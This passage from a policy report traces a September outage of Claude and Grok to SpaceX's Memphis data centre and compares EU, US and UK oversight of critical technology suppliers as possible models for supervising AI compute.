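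Anthropic needed chips quickly, and SpaceX had a site it couldn't use as planned. SpaceX had meant to train its best Grok models on Colossus 1 and two other campuses together. But those campuses are more than ten miles away and the network links were too slow, as The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* explains, citing Bloomberg. Colossus 1 also mixes several generations of chips. Chips in a large training run must stay in step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. The mix matters less when serving users, because separate groups of chips can answer separate questions.

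Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. At that rate, it would have paid $3.75 billion from July through September, more than a third of its computing costs for those months. Google also rents from SpaceX, for $920 million a month. Musk has said of the capacity Anthropic rents that "we might need it back at some point". He has described the arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, whereas OpenAI's largest contracts run for years.

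The price looks too high for Colossus 1 alone. The site supplies about 161 million chip-hours in an average month, so $1.25 billion works out to nearly $8 per chip-hour, four times the illustrative price used earlier. Either Anthropic urgently needed chips or the payment also covers capacity elsewhere.

SpaceX's business of renting out data centres is growing rapidly. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that the company now expects to build about 13 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. They think this is possible and compare it to everything Google has built since 1999.

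### A power line in Memphis

About a week after the outage, a fuller explanation appeared in 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, which draws on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. 杨 reports that construction work accidentally damaged or disturbed a power line, which took down SpaceX's large Memphis data centre. 杨 also writes that SpaceX said the failure affected tenants including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX's public apology named no tenants, so it is unclear when the company said this or whether the names came from somebody else.

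Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Claude and Grok began failing within seven minutes of each other. Claude's users received messages that the service was overloaded, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), as one would expect if Anthropic had suddenly lost some of its chips and the rest couldn't handle all the requests. Most Claude models recovered more than an hour and a half before Grok. Anthropic has other suppliers and software for moving work between them, so it could have recovered while Memphis was still down.

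Some details don't fit this explanation well. Anthropic had a separate 19-minute problem with another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which ended half an hour before the main outage. It may have been unrelated, but it could mean that Anthropic's trouble started before SpaceX's. And if Anthropic really rents all of Colossus 1, Grok must run somewhere else, so losing that building shouldn't have stopped both. Perhaps the power line fed several buildings, Grok still needs some equipment at Colossus 1, or Anthropic also rents space where Grok runs, which would help explain the price. SpaceX hasn't said whether any of these is true.

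Grok's developer services for the eastern and western United States both failed. A customer using one as a backup for the other would reasonably have thought they were separate, but both evidently depended on something in Memphis.

The site was also unusually vulnerable. SpaceX's data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi ran for months without backup power or cooling after a rushed build, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary of another report by The Information. 杨 adds that the first two had only a fraction of the spare equipment other large providers install, and that researchers lost hours of work and some training progress in early power cuts. Google's London site, by contrast, had been designed to survive the loss of a cable. SpaceX built Colossus 1 in 122 days, a speed it advertised and achieved partly by leaving protection for later. A new management team is now adding backup systems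 and testing sites more thoroughly before they open.

Google, by contrast, reported no problem with its Gemini models, and Downdetector received only about 500 reports about them. If the outage did affect the chips Google rented, hardly anyone could tell. Google may have been using those chips for research, or it may have had enough of its own elsewhere.

### Did people leaving Claude overload ChatGPT?

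OpenAI isn't known to rent anything from SpaceX, so a power cut in Memphis doesn't obviously explain why ChatGPT failed. ITPro reports that some people on X proposed a domino effect, in which Claude and Grok went down and their users all tried ChatGPT.

ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Claude and Grok, which is consistent with their users switching to ChatGPT and overloading it. It was also mid-morning in New York, when many people were at work and looking for a replacement. Displaced work also caused an overload inside Google's London region.

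Outage reports give less support to the domino theory, in which users leaving Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. If Downdetector reports were proportional to users, everyone on Claude and Grok together would add only about 7% to ChatGPT's load. This estimate is crude, and programmers who moved from Claude Code to Codex would each have used far more computing than someone asking for a recipe. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, which sent requests to the wrong place, and that is a different problem from a shortage of chips. A sudden surge can expose a routing error that was harmless before, so the domino theory could be partly right, and OpenAI would know from its traffic records.

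### How surprising would a coincidence be?

AI services have incidents so often that some will overlap by chance. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) counted about 88.8 hours of incidents at Anthropic and 44.8 hours at OpenAI in January 2026, a month of 744 hours. If the two were independent, they would be expected to overlap for:

88.8 × 44.8 ÷ 744 ≈ 5.3 hours

But much of this time came from incidents narrower than the September 3 outage. One Claude incident of more than 30 hours affected a single model, Opus 4.5. An OpenAI incident, *Some ChatGPT users may be experiencing issues with their subscription renewals* (2026), lasted over 29 hours but didn't stop anyone from chatting. Without those two, the totals fall to about 59 and 16 hours, and the expected overlap falls to an hour and a quarter.

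The companies' logs reduce it further. On January 12 Anthropic opened an incident for Opus 4.5 at 19:21, while a broader one was already under way, and closed both at 20:14, according to IsDown's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). Adding up the incidents therefore counts those 53 minutes twice. On January 14 both companies had trouble, but Claude's began about seven hours after OpenAI's ended at 01:03, the time given in OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for ChatGPT users* (2026). No major incidents overlapped that month because OpenAI recorded none, though this is less reassuring given how rarely OpenAI calls an incident major.

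The expected overlap between two companies' incidents is the product of the fractions of time each has one, so minor incidents overlap often and severe ones rarely. If two companies each have a minor fault 10% of the time, the expected overlap is more than seven hours a month. If each has a severe outage 0.5% of the time, it is about a minute. OpenAI had at least one incident open for 60% of all hours in July 2026, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), so almost any long Claude incident that month would have coincided with one at OpenAI.

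Availability is a better measure of serious trouble. In early September OpenAI reported 99.64% for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic 99.4% for Claude's website. Independent services with those figures would be down together for:

0.36% × 0.6% × 129,600 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes a quarter

That average is equivalent to a one-hour joint outage about every five years. Yet ChatGPT and Claude failed together in June 2024, November 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. Some of those outages may have been brief, but the two services clearly don't fail independently, and the Cloudflare fault in November 2025 was a confirmed shared cause.

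For September 3 it helps to take the services in pairs. Anthropic's log shows at least four other serious Claude incidents in the previous five weeks, including the one in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6018* (2026), or roughly one every nine days. The chance that one would start within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is then:

14 minutes ÷ 12,960 minutes ≈ 1 in 900

Incidents are probably more common during American working hours, and the log may contain others. Even if Claude were six times as likely to fail at that hour, its chance of failing then would be only about 1 in 150. Those odds, the lease and the reported damage to the power line make coincidence a poor explanation for Claude and Grok failing together.

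Coincidence is a much better explanation for ChatGPT's outage than for Claude's. OpenAI logged 40 incidents in September, so the chance that at least one would begin during Grok's outage of 3 hours and 37 minutes was about 18%. Most of those incidents were probably much smaller than this one. If ChatGPT's 467 minutes of downtime in 90 days had come as eight one-hour outages, the chance would be just over 1%. The true figure is probably between the two, which would make the overlap unlucky but not extraordinary. Most plausibly, the Memphis failure hit Grok and Claude, and OpenAI had a separate fault, perhaps made worse by an influx of users.

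### Which product runs where

Outsiders can find out a lot about SpaceX's data centres, but photographs can't show whether the chips inside are serving Claude's users, training Grok or working for Google. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reports that a satellite image from July showed 720 large Tesla batteries at the Memphis hub. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that Mississippi regulators counted 69 temporary gas turbines at a plant that powers one of the data centres, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged.

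Anthropic has explained earlier outages, sometimes blaming a supplier. It blamed Google Cloud by name in June 2025. In March 2026, according to *Incident History*, it explained that routine maintenance had slowed its main database, and on August 28 it blamed "an issue with an upstream cloud provider". It gave no such detail about the September outage six days later. Its contract with SpaceX may restrict what it can say, or it may not have wanted to draw attention to its dependence on a rival.

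Customers can't plan a backup properly without this information. Suppose a company uses Claude and keeps Grok in reserve, and each is down 0.6% of the time. By the earlier formula, both will be down at once for about five minutes a quarter if they fail independently, but for about 80 minutes if a tenth of each one's downtime comes from failures in Memphis. The company couldn't learn which figure applies from either supplier's technical documentation. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, had an outage on September 3 because Claude and Grok had both failed. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, customers can't judge how likely such an event is to happen again.

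Publishing a full list of sites would help attackers choose a target, and rivals could learn how much capacity each product has. The list would also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic's software moves work between suppliers. It would be enough to tell customers, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, how much of a service would survive the loss of its largest site and whether the backup service uses the same site.

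Officials trying to map compute need more than a list of owners or customers. An ownership register would list Colossus 1 under SpaceX, although Anthropic rents it, and a customer list would show Anthropic but not what it used the chips for. Under the earlier assumptions, 220,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days, though the site's mix of chips would probably make it slower. Either side can also end the lease with 90 days' notice, so another developer could be using those chips before the next annual survey.

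## Supervision of technology providers to banks in the European Union and the United States

Claude and Grok probably both depended on a site in Memphis, but companies that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup could not have learned this from either supplier. Financial firms in the European Union have to report their technology suppliers every year. Supervisors combine the reports to find suppliers that many firms share, and can then inspect the most important ones. American bank regulators have been able to examine suppliers since 1962, but they don't publish a list of those they examine.

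The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to about 22,000 banks, insurers, fund managers, exchanges and other financial firms. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and its counterparts for insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA) share the work of designating critical third parties, which DORA calls "critical ICT third-party providers", and overseeing them directly. In the first year of reporting under DORA, nearly a third of major technology incidents at financial firms came from suppliers and other outside parties, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

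### How a supplier gets onto the European list

Each firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services. The register has more detail on contracts that support a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm or its services. These details include where the supplier keeps data, which subcontractors it relies on, how hard it would be to replace, and whether the firm has a plan for leaving the supplier. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three European authorities.

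This information was of poor quality at first. In a 2024 trial with about a thousand firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 of the authorities' data checks, though many of the others failed only a few. Still, a supplier listed under three different names in three banks' registers will look like three small suppliers unless someone matches the names.

The authorities then assess suppliers on four criteria, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, a law firm's briefing, summarises:

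- how much damage a large failure at the supplier would do to the financial system;
- how important the firms that depend on it are;
- how heavily banking, insurance and securities firms rely on it;
- how easily those firms could replace it.

In the two-step assessment, a supplier normally has to pass all the minimum tests before the authorities apply further ones, according to the Official Journal of the EU's *Assessment approach* (2024). Two of the minimum tests measure the supplier's reach, one based on the share of financial firms of each type that use it for critical or important functions and the other based on the value of those firms' assets, according to the Official Journal of the EU's *Systemic impact of ICT third-party service providers* (2024). A supplier could therefore fail because it serves only two banks, however large, or because its hundreds of customers are all tiny brokers.

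A supplier that the authorities assess as critical receives formal notice and has six weeks to argue against designation. The authorities then make a final decision and publish a list of critical suppliers, which they update every year. A supplier left off the list can apply to be added. It pays a €50,000 fee and gets an answer within six months, according to the EBA's *DORA oversight* page.

The European Supervisory Authorities' official guide, *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA): Oversight of critical third-party providers* (2025), lists SWIFT, the payment-message network, as exempt from this oversight because central banks already oversee it. Companies that provide technology only within their own corporate group are also exempt. That is reasonable in finance, where supervisors can question the bank that owns the technology company. The same exemption in an oversight scheme for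 AI compute would leave out most of the chips that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use.

### The first nineteen

The authorities published the first list on November 18, 2025. It has 19 providers, which fall roughly into five groups. Huertas and Schmidt name them all in *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

| Main business | Designated companies |
| --- | --- |
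| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data centre buildings | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Technology services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and business software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP |

The landlords and telephone companies are included because a bank may use two cloud providers without knowing that both rent space in the same building or send data through the same cable. Huertas and Schmidt warn that such shared suppliers can make a simple diversification plan worthless.

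More than half of the 19 providers belong to American groups. Steven Maijoor, who heads supervision at the Dutch central bank, expects AI to increase banks' dependence on companies outside Europe and has called for urgent action, according to Bloomberg's *AI Raises Big Tech’s Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025).

Cloudflare, which is not on the list, had its worst outage since 2019 on the day the list came out. Morgan Lewis suggests that supervisors may still reach such companies indirectly, by examining how a designated provider manages its own suppliers. That would help where Cloudflare supplies Microsoft or Oracle, but not where a bank buys protection for its website directly from Cloudflare.

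Several companies that matter a great deal to AI are also missing from the list. It includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all supply Anthropic, but not CoreWeave or SpaceX, whose Memphis failure probably took down part of Claude. DORA counts the financial firms a provider serves, and CoreWeave and SpaceX serve few directly, so neither omission is a mistake. But the tests would need rewriting for AI. SpaceX's best-known tenants are only two companies, Anthropic and Google, so a test based on the number of customers would miss it. The share of all frontier compute that a supplier provides would be a much better measure.

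### What the authorities can order

| Power | What it allows | If the provider refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | Obtaining contracts, incident reports, audits and other documents | Daily penalty, if the authorities made the request by formal decision |
| General investigation | Examining records and questioning staff about a particular risk | Daily penalty |
| Inspection | Entering offices and data centres | Daily penalty |
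| Follow-up report | Finding out what the provider did about a recommendation | Daily penalty |
| Recommendation | Proposing changes to security, subcontracting or the design of a service | No penalty, but the provider must explain its refusal |

The daily penalty is at most 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous year, and it can run for no more than six months, according to the regulation's text in the Official Journal of the EU (2022). The authorities must first give the provider at least 30 days to comply. A provider with annual turnover of €100 billion would pay up to:

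€100 billion ÷ 365 × 1% ≈ €2.7 million a day

Over six months this comes to about €500 million, or 0.5% of a year's turnover. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. The maximum also depends on whose turnover counts, because the list names European subsidiaries of Amazon and Google, which have much smaller sales than their parent companies.

Under DORA, authorities can use this penalty to enforce their right to information, access and follow-up reports, but not to make a provider follow a recommendation. If inspectors recommend that Amazon divide a regional database into smaller cells, Amazon can decline and explain why. Some legal summaries leave the impression that the penalty also covers ignored recommendations. Huertas and Schmidt, for example, describe penalties as a response to non-compliance without distinguishing ignored recommendations from failures to provide information, access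 or reports.

DORA leaves providers this freedom because companies such as Amazon aren't financial firms. A bank needs a licence, so its supervisor can order changes and ultimately close it, but a cloud provider has no financial licence. EU law has also long limited how much discretion lawmakers can give agencies, which probably made binding orders on software design harder to justify. Such orders are also risky in practice, because changing a system with millions of users may cause an outage, and the engineers who run the system usually understand it better than an inspector does.

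A provider has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it refuses. If it doesn't answer, or its reasons are inadequate, the authorities can disclose this publicly. National supervisors then ask the banks what they are doing about the risk. As a last resort, a supervisor can make its banks suspend their use of the service, wholly or partly, or end the contract. This power belongs to the national supervisors, as Huertas and Schmidt say, although Morgan Lewis attributes it to the European authorities.

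Ordering banks to leave a provider is a weak last resort because the authorities choose which providers to oversee partly on the basis that banks can't easily replace them. If a supervisor told every bank in its country to leave Amazon, it could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. Amazon would know this, so a threat to suspend one service or forbid new uses is more believable. National supervisors could still reach different decisions about the same recommendation.

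The authorities also have limited reach outside the EU, where DORA lets them inspect premises only if the provider consents and the other country's authorities don't object. The software that took down Amazon's database in 2025 was the same in every region, so its plans and tests may have been as relevant to a bank in Frankfurt as to one in Virginia. The authorities can demand documents through a provider's European subsidiary, but documents are a poor substitute for talking to the engineers. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control over cloud providers the EU has gained.

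### The first year of examinations

Each of the 19 providers has a joint examination team of staff from the European authorities and national supervisors. PwC Legal (2026) reports that the authorities began setting up the teams by the end of 2025 and drafted a plan for each provider. Their work programme scheduled the first examinations for 2026, according to GRC Report's *ESAs Set Out 2026 Agenda with Focus on DORA Oversight*.

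The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a statement aimed mainly at financial firms, describes their work on AI. By the end of July 2026, the authorities had asked relevant providers how they identified risks from frontier models, what they had done to reduce those risks, and how they were using the models to improve their own defences. The answers fed into the yearly risk assessment and the plan for 2027, when examinations should cover these threats more fully.

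Their main concern was that attackers would use AI to find flaws in shared systems, which is a different problem from a bank losing access to an AI model it depends on. The statement also recommends that banks map their dependencies and prepare for several systems failing at once, but it puts no new duties on AI developers. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the statement will affect developers through their customers' contracts. A bank must already secure the right to audit a supplier, be told about incidents, move its data elsewhere and end the contract. An AI developer that wants the bank's business will face more questions about its cloud providers and backup plans.

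PwC Legal reported in July that the authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any designated provider. This is little evidence of how well the system works, because enforcement is unnecessary when a provider accepts a recommendation, and supervisors normally keep examination findings confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the teams have corrected a serious weakness or spent most of the year reviewing policies.

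Officials said at a conference in Paris on December 2 that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for the list in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in being supervised. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, and officials gave no timetable.

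A company might volunteer for designation to help it sell to cautious banks. Morgan Lewis expects designated providers to argue that direct oversight should satisfy some of their customers' demands for checks. Whether a developer qualifies will depend on how banks use its models. Staff who ask Claude to shorten a memo can switch to another model in minutes, but a bank that has built its fraud checks around Claude would need to test a replacement thoroughly first.

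Designation could also answer the question that the September outage left open for outsiders. Inspectors examining Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers could ask how much of the service it sells to banks runs in Memphis, and what would happen if that site failed again. Anthropic's customers would probably not see the answer, but the inspectors would, and they could demand improvements.

### American examiners without a public list

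In the United States, the main law is the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. If a bank hires another company to do certain work, federal regulators can examine that work as though the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency often examine large suppliers together and share reports with the banks that use them.

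The law's list of services reflects banking in 1962 and includes sorting cheques, calculating interest and "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Regulators have long applied the list to data processing. An AI model that reconciles accounts seems to fit easily, but one that drafts advertisements might not.

| | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers that authorities can examine directly | Designated providers | Any company doing covered work for a supervised bank |
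| How authorities learn of contracts | Yearly registers | Notices from individual banks |
| How they choose whom to examine | Published criteria | Regulators' own judgement of risk |
| Public list | Yes | No |

The American approach can reach a new supplier sooner, because regulators don't have to wait for an annual designation. But it is harder for outsiders to judge, and it has gaps. For example, the regulator of credit unions, which are member-owned banks, has had no general power to examine their technology suppliers since a temporary one expired at the end of 2001.

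The public rarely learns about these examinations, but in August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon site in Virginia that April. Days before the report, the bank Capital One had disclosed that an intruder had taken data on about 106 million people from its systems on Amazon's cloud. The intruder had exploited a badly configured firewall, so moving to a different provider would not necessarily have prevented the theft. But the case drew attention to how much financial data a few companies held.

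Later that month two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked the Treasury secretary to have the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google considered for designation as systemically important financial market utilities. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that the secretary chairs, had given this status to eight organisations in 2012, including clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and make sure trades go through. Porter and Velázquez argued that banks' dependence on so few clouds, with few substitutes, created a risk that existing supervision did not cover.

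They had identified a real gap, but the status didn't suit a cloud provider. A financial market utility runs a system for moving money or settling trades, while Amazon rents computers to companies that do so. Designation would also have made Amazon eligible for an account at the Federal Reserve and, in an emergency, possibly a loan. Regulators could already examine services essential to a designated clearing house, including those from a cloud provider. The council doesn't appear to have designated any cloud provider since.

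In February 2023 the US Treasury published a report on financial firms' use of the cloud. It found that banks often couldn't get enough information from providers to judge the risks of using them, that smaller banks had little bargaining power over contracts, and that regulators lacked good common data on how concentrated the market was. The Treasury neither encouraged nor discouraged using the cloud and imposed no new requirements. It set up a group of officials and industry executives to work on better information, shared definitions and incident plans.

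The finding about data is the best argument for the European registers. American regulators may know a lot about one bank's contract with Microsoft and still struggle to say how many banks would lose payment services if one Microsoft region failed. In 2026 they had no public equivalent of the European list or the British one. The British list reached nine firms that November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

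Much public attention has since moved from the cloud to AI. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that American and European supervisors were questioning banks in October 2026 about AI agents, models built in China and plans for recovering from cyberattacks. Asking banks is a sensible start, but they can describe only the dependencies they know about.

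### A register of computing contracts

An AI version of the European register would have large developers list every compute supplier, along with the site, the number and type of chips, the length of the contract and any company behind the supplier. Suppliers could report the same contracts separately. Officials could then compare the two sets of reports and find missing entries far more reliably than Cape Fear Advisors could from securities filings.

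Reporting by both cloud providers and their customers matters more in AI than in finance. One bank's mistake barely changes Amazon's score when 22,000 firms report, but there are only five leading AI developers, so a single omission could hide a huge site. If Anthropic had left Colossus 1 out of its return, officials relying on developers' returns alone would have missed 220,000 chips.

Annual filing would also be too slow for short leases such as Anthropic's in Memphis. Even under the American limit of 30 days, a frontier training run could finish before the filing is due. For very large clusters, developers and suppliers would need to file before the customer starts using the chips.

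Banks also file because they need licences, and supervisors know who they are. Most places don't require a licence to train an AI model, so an unknown developer could fail to file, and probably only its supplier's report would reveal it.

Governments could get more suppliers to report by regulating them through their customers, as DORA does as a last resort. They could forbid developers above a certain size to rent from any supplier that refused to report or admit inspectors. A small cloud company would then need to accept the rules to win a large developer's business, even if no official had heard of the company. The ban would not stop a developer and a supplier from colluding to hide.

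### Testing whether a supplier can be replaced

One test under DORA is how easily a bank could replace a supplier for a particular function. For AI compute, this test would have to be applied separately to training and to serving users. Suppose a developer has a million chips, of which 600,000 serve users at busy times and 400,000 do research and training. If it loses a supplier with 300,000 chips, the remaining 700,000 can still serve everyone, provided that its software can move the work and its engineers are willing to stop most of the research. The supplier is replaceable for serving users, but a training run that needs 300,000 linked chips may have to wait months.

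A developer's answer can also be misleading on its own, because every developer may be counting on the same spare chips. The authorities would have to add up the chips needed for all the planned moves and compare the total with the number available, which no developer can do alone.

The test would have a second use in AI that it doesn't have under DORA, because a supplier that a developer can't replace is both a risk to the developer's service and the supplier best placed to stop a dangerous training run. Microsoft's action against the Israeli military achieved little partly because the customer could go elsewhere. DORA pushes banks to prepare exit plans and keep their data portable. The same policy for AI developers would make services more reliable, but it would also make a cut-off easier to escape.

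Officials can reduce the conflict by treating training differently from serving users. They could require spare capacity and tested backups for models that hospitals or banks depend on, without helping developers to move unfinished training runs. But the same chips can do both jobs, so developers could use the spare capacity for training unless somebody checks how they use it.

### What inspectors would look at

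Inspection carries over more directly. Examiners who can enter a data centre and demand its records could count chips, compare power bills with declared use, and check that a supplier's staff can shut down a customer's machines when the control plane fails. They could also look for mistakes that customers cannot see. For example, an examiner who asked where each copy of Apigee X ran in Google's London region could have spotted that two of the three sat in one zone.

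Inspectors are unlikely to find every fault. Amazon's own engineers missed the race condition in their address system for years, and inspectors would probably have missed it too. Inspectors are more likely to help by making a provider test its recovery plans, or by asking whether a backup uses the same program as the original. The problem in Memphis would have been easier to find, if reports that data centres there ran for months without backup power are right.

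DORA's inspectors have no mandate to examine what customers compute. Under the official guide, oversight covers only technology services for regulated financial firms, which excludes issues that affect only a provider's other customers. A team checking whether Amazon can keep a bank's database running has no reason to ask whether other chips in the same data center are training a frontier model. The American act is likewise limited to work done for banks.

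This limit reflects the purpose of the two regimes. A supervisor can judge whether a payment service will survive a power cut without knowing what people are buying. But an AI overseer needs to know whether the model inside a cluster could help someone attack a hospital, and can't learn that from the quality of the cluster's generators or the number of its network links. The penalties would also be too slow to control a training run, because a supplier could refuse an inspection for 30 days before the first daily penalty fell due.

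Banks handle suspicious customers under different laws, the know-your-customer rules on which Egan and Heim based their proposal. Copying DORA would therefore give governments trained inspectors and a better map of shared dependencies, but they would still need someone qualified to examine the models and a separate legal duty to report large training runs.

It might also be better for separate teams to inspect resilience and investigate AI developers. A provider's engineers have good reason to tell resilience inspectors about a weakness, because the inspectors can help them get money to fix it. They may say less if the same inspectors are also collecting evidence against an important customer. The two teams could still share the contract register and the chip count, while the investigators ask separately for anything about a customer's computing.

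## The United Kingdom's regime for critical third parties and its first major outage

British regulators can order a critical supplier to change how it runs a service, which the European authorities cannot do under DORA. But they had no suppliers to oversee until July 13, 2026, when the Treasury designated companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first critical third parties. Ninety-nine days later, part of Google's London region lost power.

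### From the first warnings to the first designations

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, began monitoring financial firms' reliance on outside suppliers in 2017 and on cloud providers in particular in 2018. In 2019 the Treasury Committee, made up of members of Parliament who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, reported on computer failures at banks. A-Team Insight quotes the committee as seeing "a considerable case for the regulation of these cloud service providers". The Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few suppliers could make the financial system less stable unless regulators oversaw the suppliers directly.

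Parliament provided the legal powers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Three regulators share the work: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers. Their rules came into force on January 1, 2025, but apply only to designated suppliers, and there were none for another 18 months.

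The Treasury can designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. Unlike the European tests, the law sets no numerical minimum, so the Treasury can designate an unusual supplier without waiting for it to reach a certain size. However, suppliers near the borderline will find the decision harder to predict.

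Normally the regulators recommend a supplier for designation, the supplier has about three months to respond, and the Treasury decides within another three months, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). The Treasury can also designate a supplier without a recommendation. Parliament does not debate or vote on designations.

After Amazon's Virginia outage disrupted Lloyds Banking Group in October 2025, the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, wrote to ask why the Treasury had not designated Amazon as a critical third party (Computer Weekly, 2025). The next month, a Treasury official, James Fairburn, indicated that decisions would take around six months once the regulators had supplied a list, according to Financial Institutions News. RegTech Analyst's *UK finance warned on risks of major tech partners* reports that the FCA's deputy chief executive,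 Sarah Pritchard, said the regulators stood "ready to supervise" once the Treasury had made a designation.

The providers don't seem to have caused the delay. Amazon and Google both told the Committee that they expected to be designated, and Google said it was already prepared, according to Claims Journal (2026). The Treasury probably wanted a strong case for the first designations, since a company could challenge a poorly supported designation in court. That might explain a delay of a few months, but it is unlikely to explain one of eighteen months.

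The delay mattered because some duties start only after a provider has been designated for some time. If the regulators had recommended the four companies in January 2025 and the Treasury had taken six months to designate them, it would have done so before Amazon's outage. The providers would have finished their first year of duties by July 2026, three months before the London power failure.

### What a designated provider has to do

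The regulators' rules begin with six fundamental rules. A provider must:

1. act with integrity;
2. use due skill, care and diligence;
3. act prudently;
4. have effective systems for managing risk;
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly;
6. be open and cooperative with the regulators, and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

These are close to the Prudential Regulation Authority's rules for banks, but they leave out two, which require adequate financial resources and preparation for an orderly failure. That gap is small for Amazon or Microsoft, which are very profitable, but it could be large for a company that is still losing money.

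More specific requirements cover governance, risk management, the provider's own suppliers, cybersecurity, changes to systems, mapping, incidents, and what happens to customers when a service ends. Most of them apply only to "systemic" services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. When the Treasury designates a provider, it privately tells the company which services it considers material, and the regulators can revise the selection later. A bank can therefore learn from the public list that regulators oversee Google Cloud, but not whether they oversee the particular database it uses.

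For each systemic service, the provider must map the people, buildings, equipment, software and outside companies the service needs, and how they depend on one another. The provider also sets a limit on tolerable disruption and tests whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

A provider and a bank may set different limits on how long an outage can last. Suppose a bank aims to restore card payments within two hours, but its cloud provider tolerates a six-hour outage of the database that supports them. If the provider takes five hours to recover in a test, it meets its own limit but causes the bank to miss its target. The regulators oversee both companies, so they are well placed to notice the difference.

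During a serious incident, the provider reports in phases. It must send the first report without undue delay, describing what has failed and whom it affects. Further reports follow when the situation changes significantly. After resolving the incident, the provider sends a final report explaining the cause and what it will do to prevent a repeat. It must also inform affected financial firms so that they can decide whether to switch to a backup.

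The provider also assesses its own compliance, first in an interim report and then every year. If the regulators doubt an assessment, they can require a review by an outside expert. Claims Journal (2024) compares these reviews to the "section 166" reports that financial firms already have to commission.

The rules take effect on designation, but the main documents and tests are due later. For the first four providers, the dates were:

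| Duty | When it applied |
| --- | --- |
| Fundamental rules, risk management and incident reports | July 13, 2026 |
| Interim self-assessment | By October 13, 2026 |
| Map of each systemic service | By July 13, 2027 |
| First full self-assessment, including test results | By July 13, 2027 |
| Independent review | Whenever the regulators require one |

### Orders without fines

If a provider breaks the rules, the regulators can investigate, publicly criticise it, or direct it to take or stop a particular action. They can also restrict the services it offers to financial firms or, as a last resort, ban it from serving them, but they cannot fine it.

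For correcting a known weakness, a direction is more useful than the European authorities' recommendations. If inspectors wanted Amazon to divide a regional database into smaller cells, a British direction would bind the company, at least for services to British financial firms. But Amazon runs much the same software everywhere, so a change in London might require changes worldwide, which the company would surely resist. A ban would disrupt the banks themselves, as it would in the EU. The regulators cannot impose fines, so they have few options between public criticism and orders that directly affect the service. Criticism may still be fairly effective against a company that sells reliability to cautious customers.

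Banks remain responsible for their own services whichever supplier they use, and the regulators already enforce this. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, partly because it had not managed its main supplier well enough, even though the supplier belonged to the same corporate group.

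If responsibility passed to the cloud provider, a bank could save money by keeping everything in one zone and then blame the provider when the zone failed. Heaton (2026) points out in *Which suppliers could you not work without for a day?* that Google has only one region in the United Kingdom, in London. A Google customer that wants a second region must therefore either keep a copy of its systems abroad or, to keep both copies in Britain, use another provider as well. Only the bank can weigh the cost of a second region against the harm an outage would do to its customers.

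The argument is weaker for faults that a bank can't see, such as the misplaced copies of Apigee X in London. Direct oversight is most useful for such faults.

### What the regulators could have prevented in London

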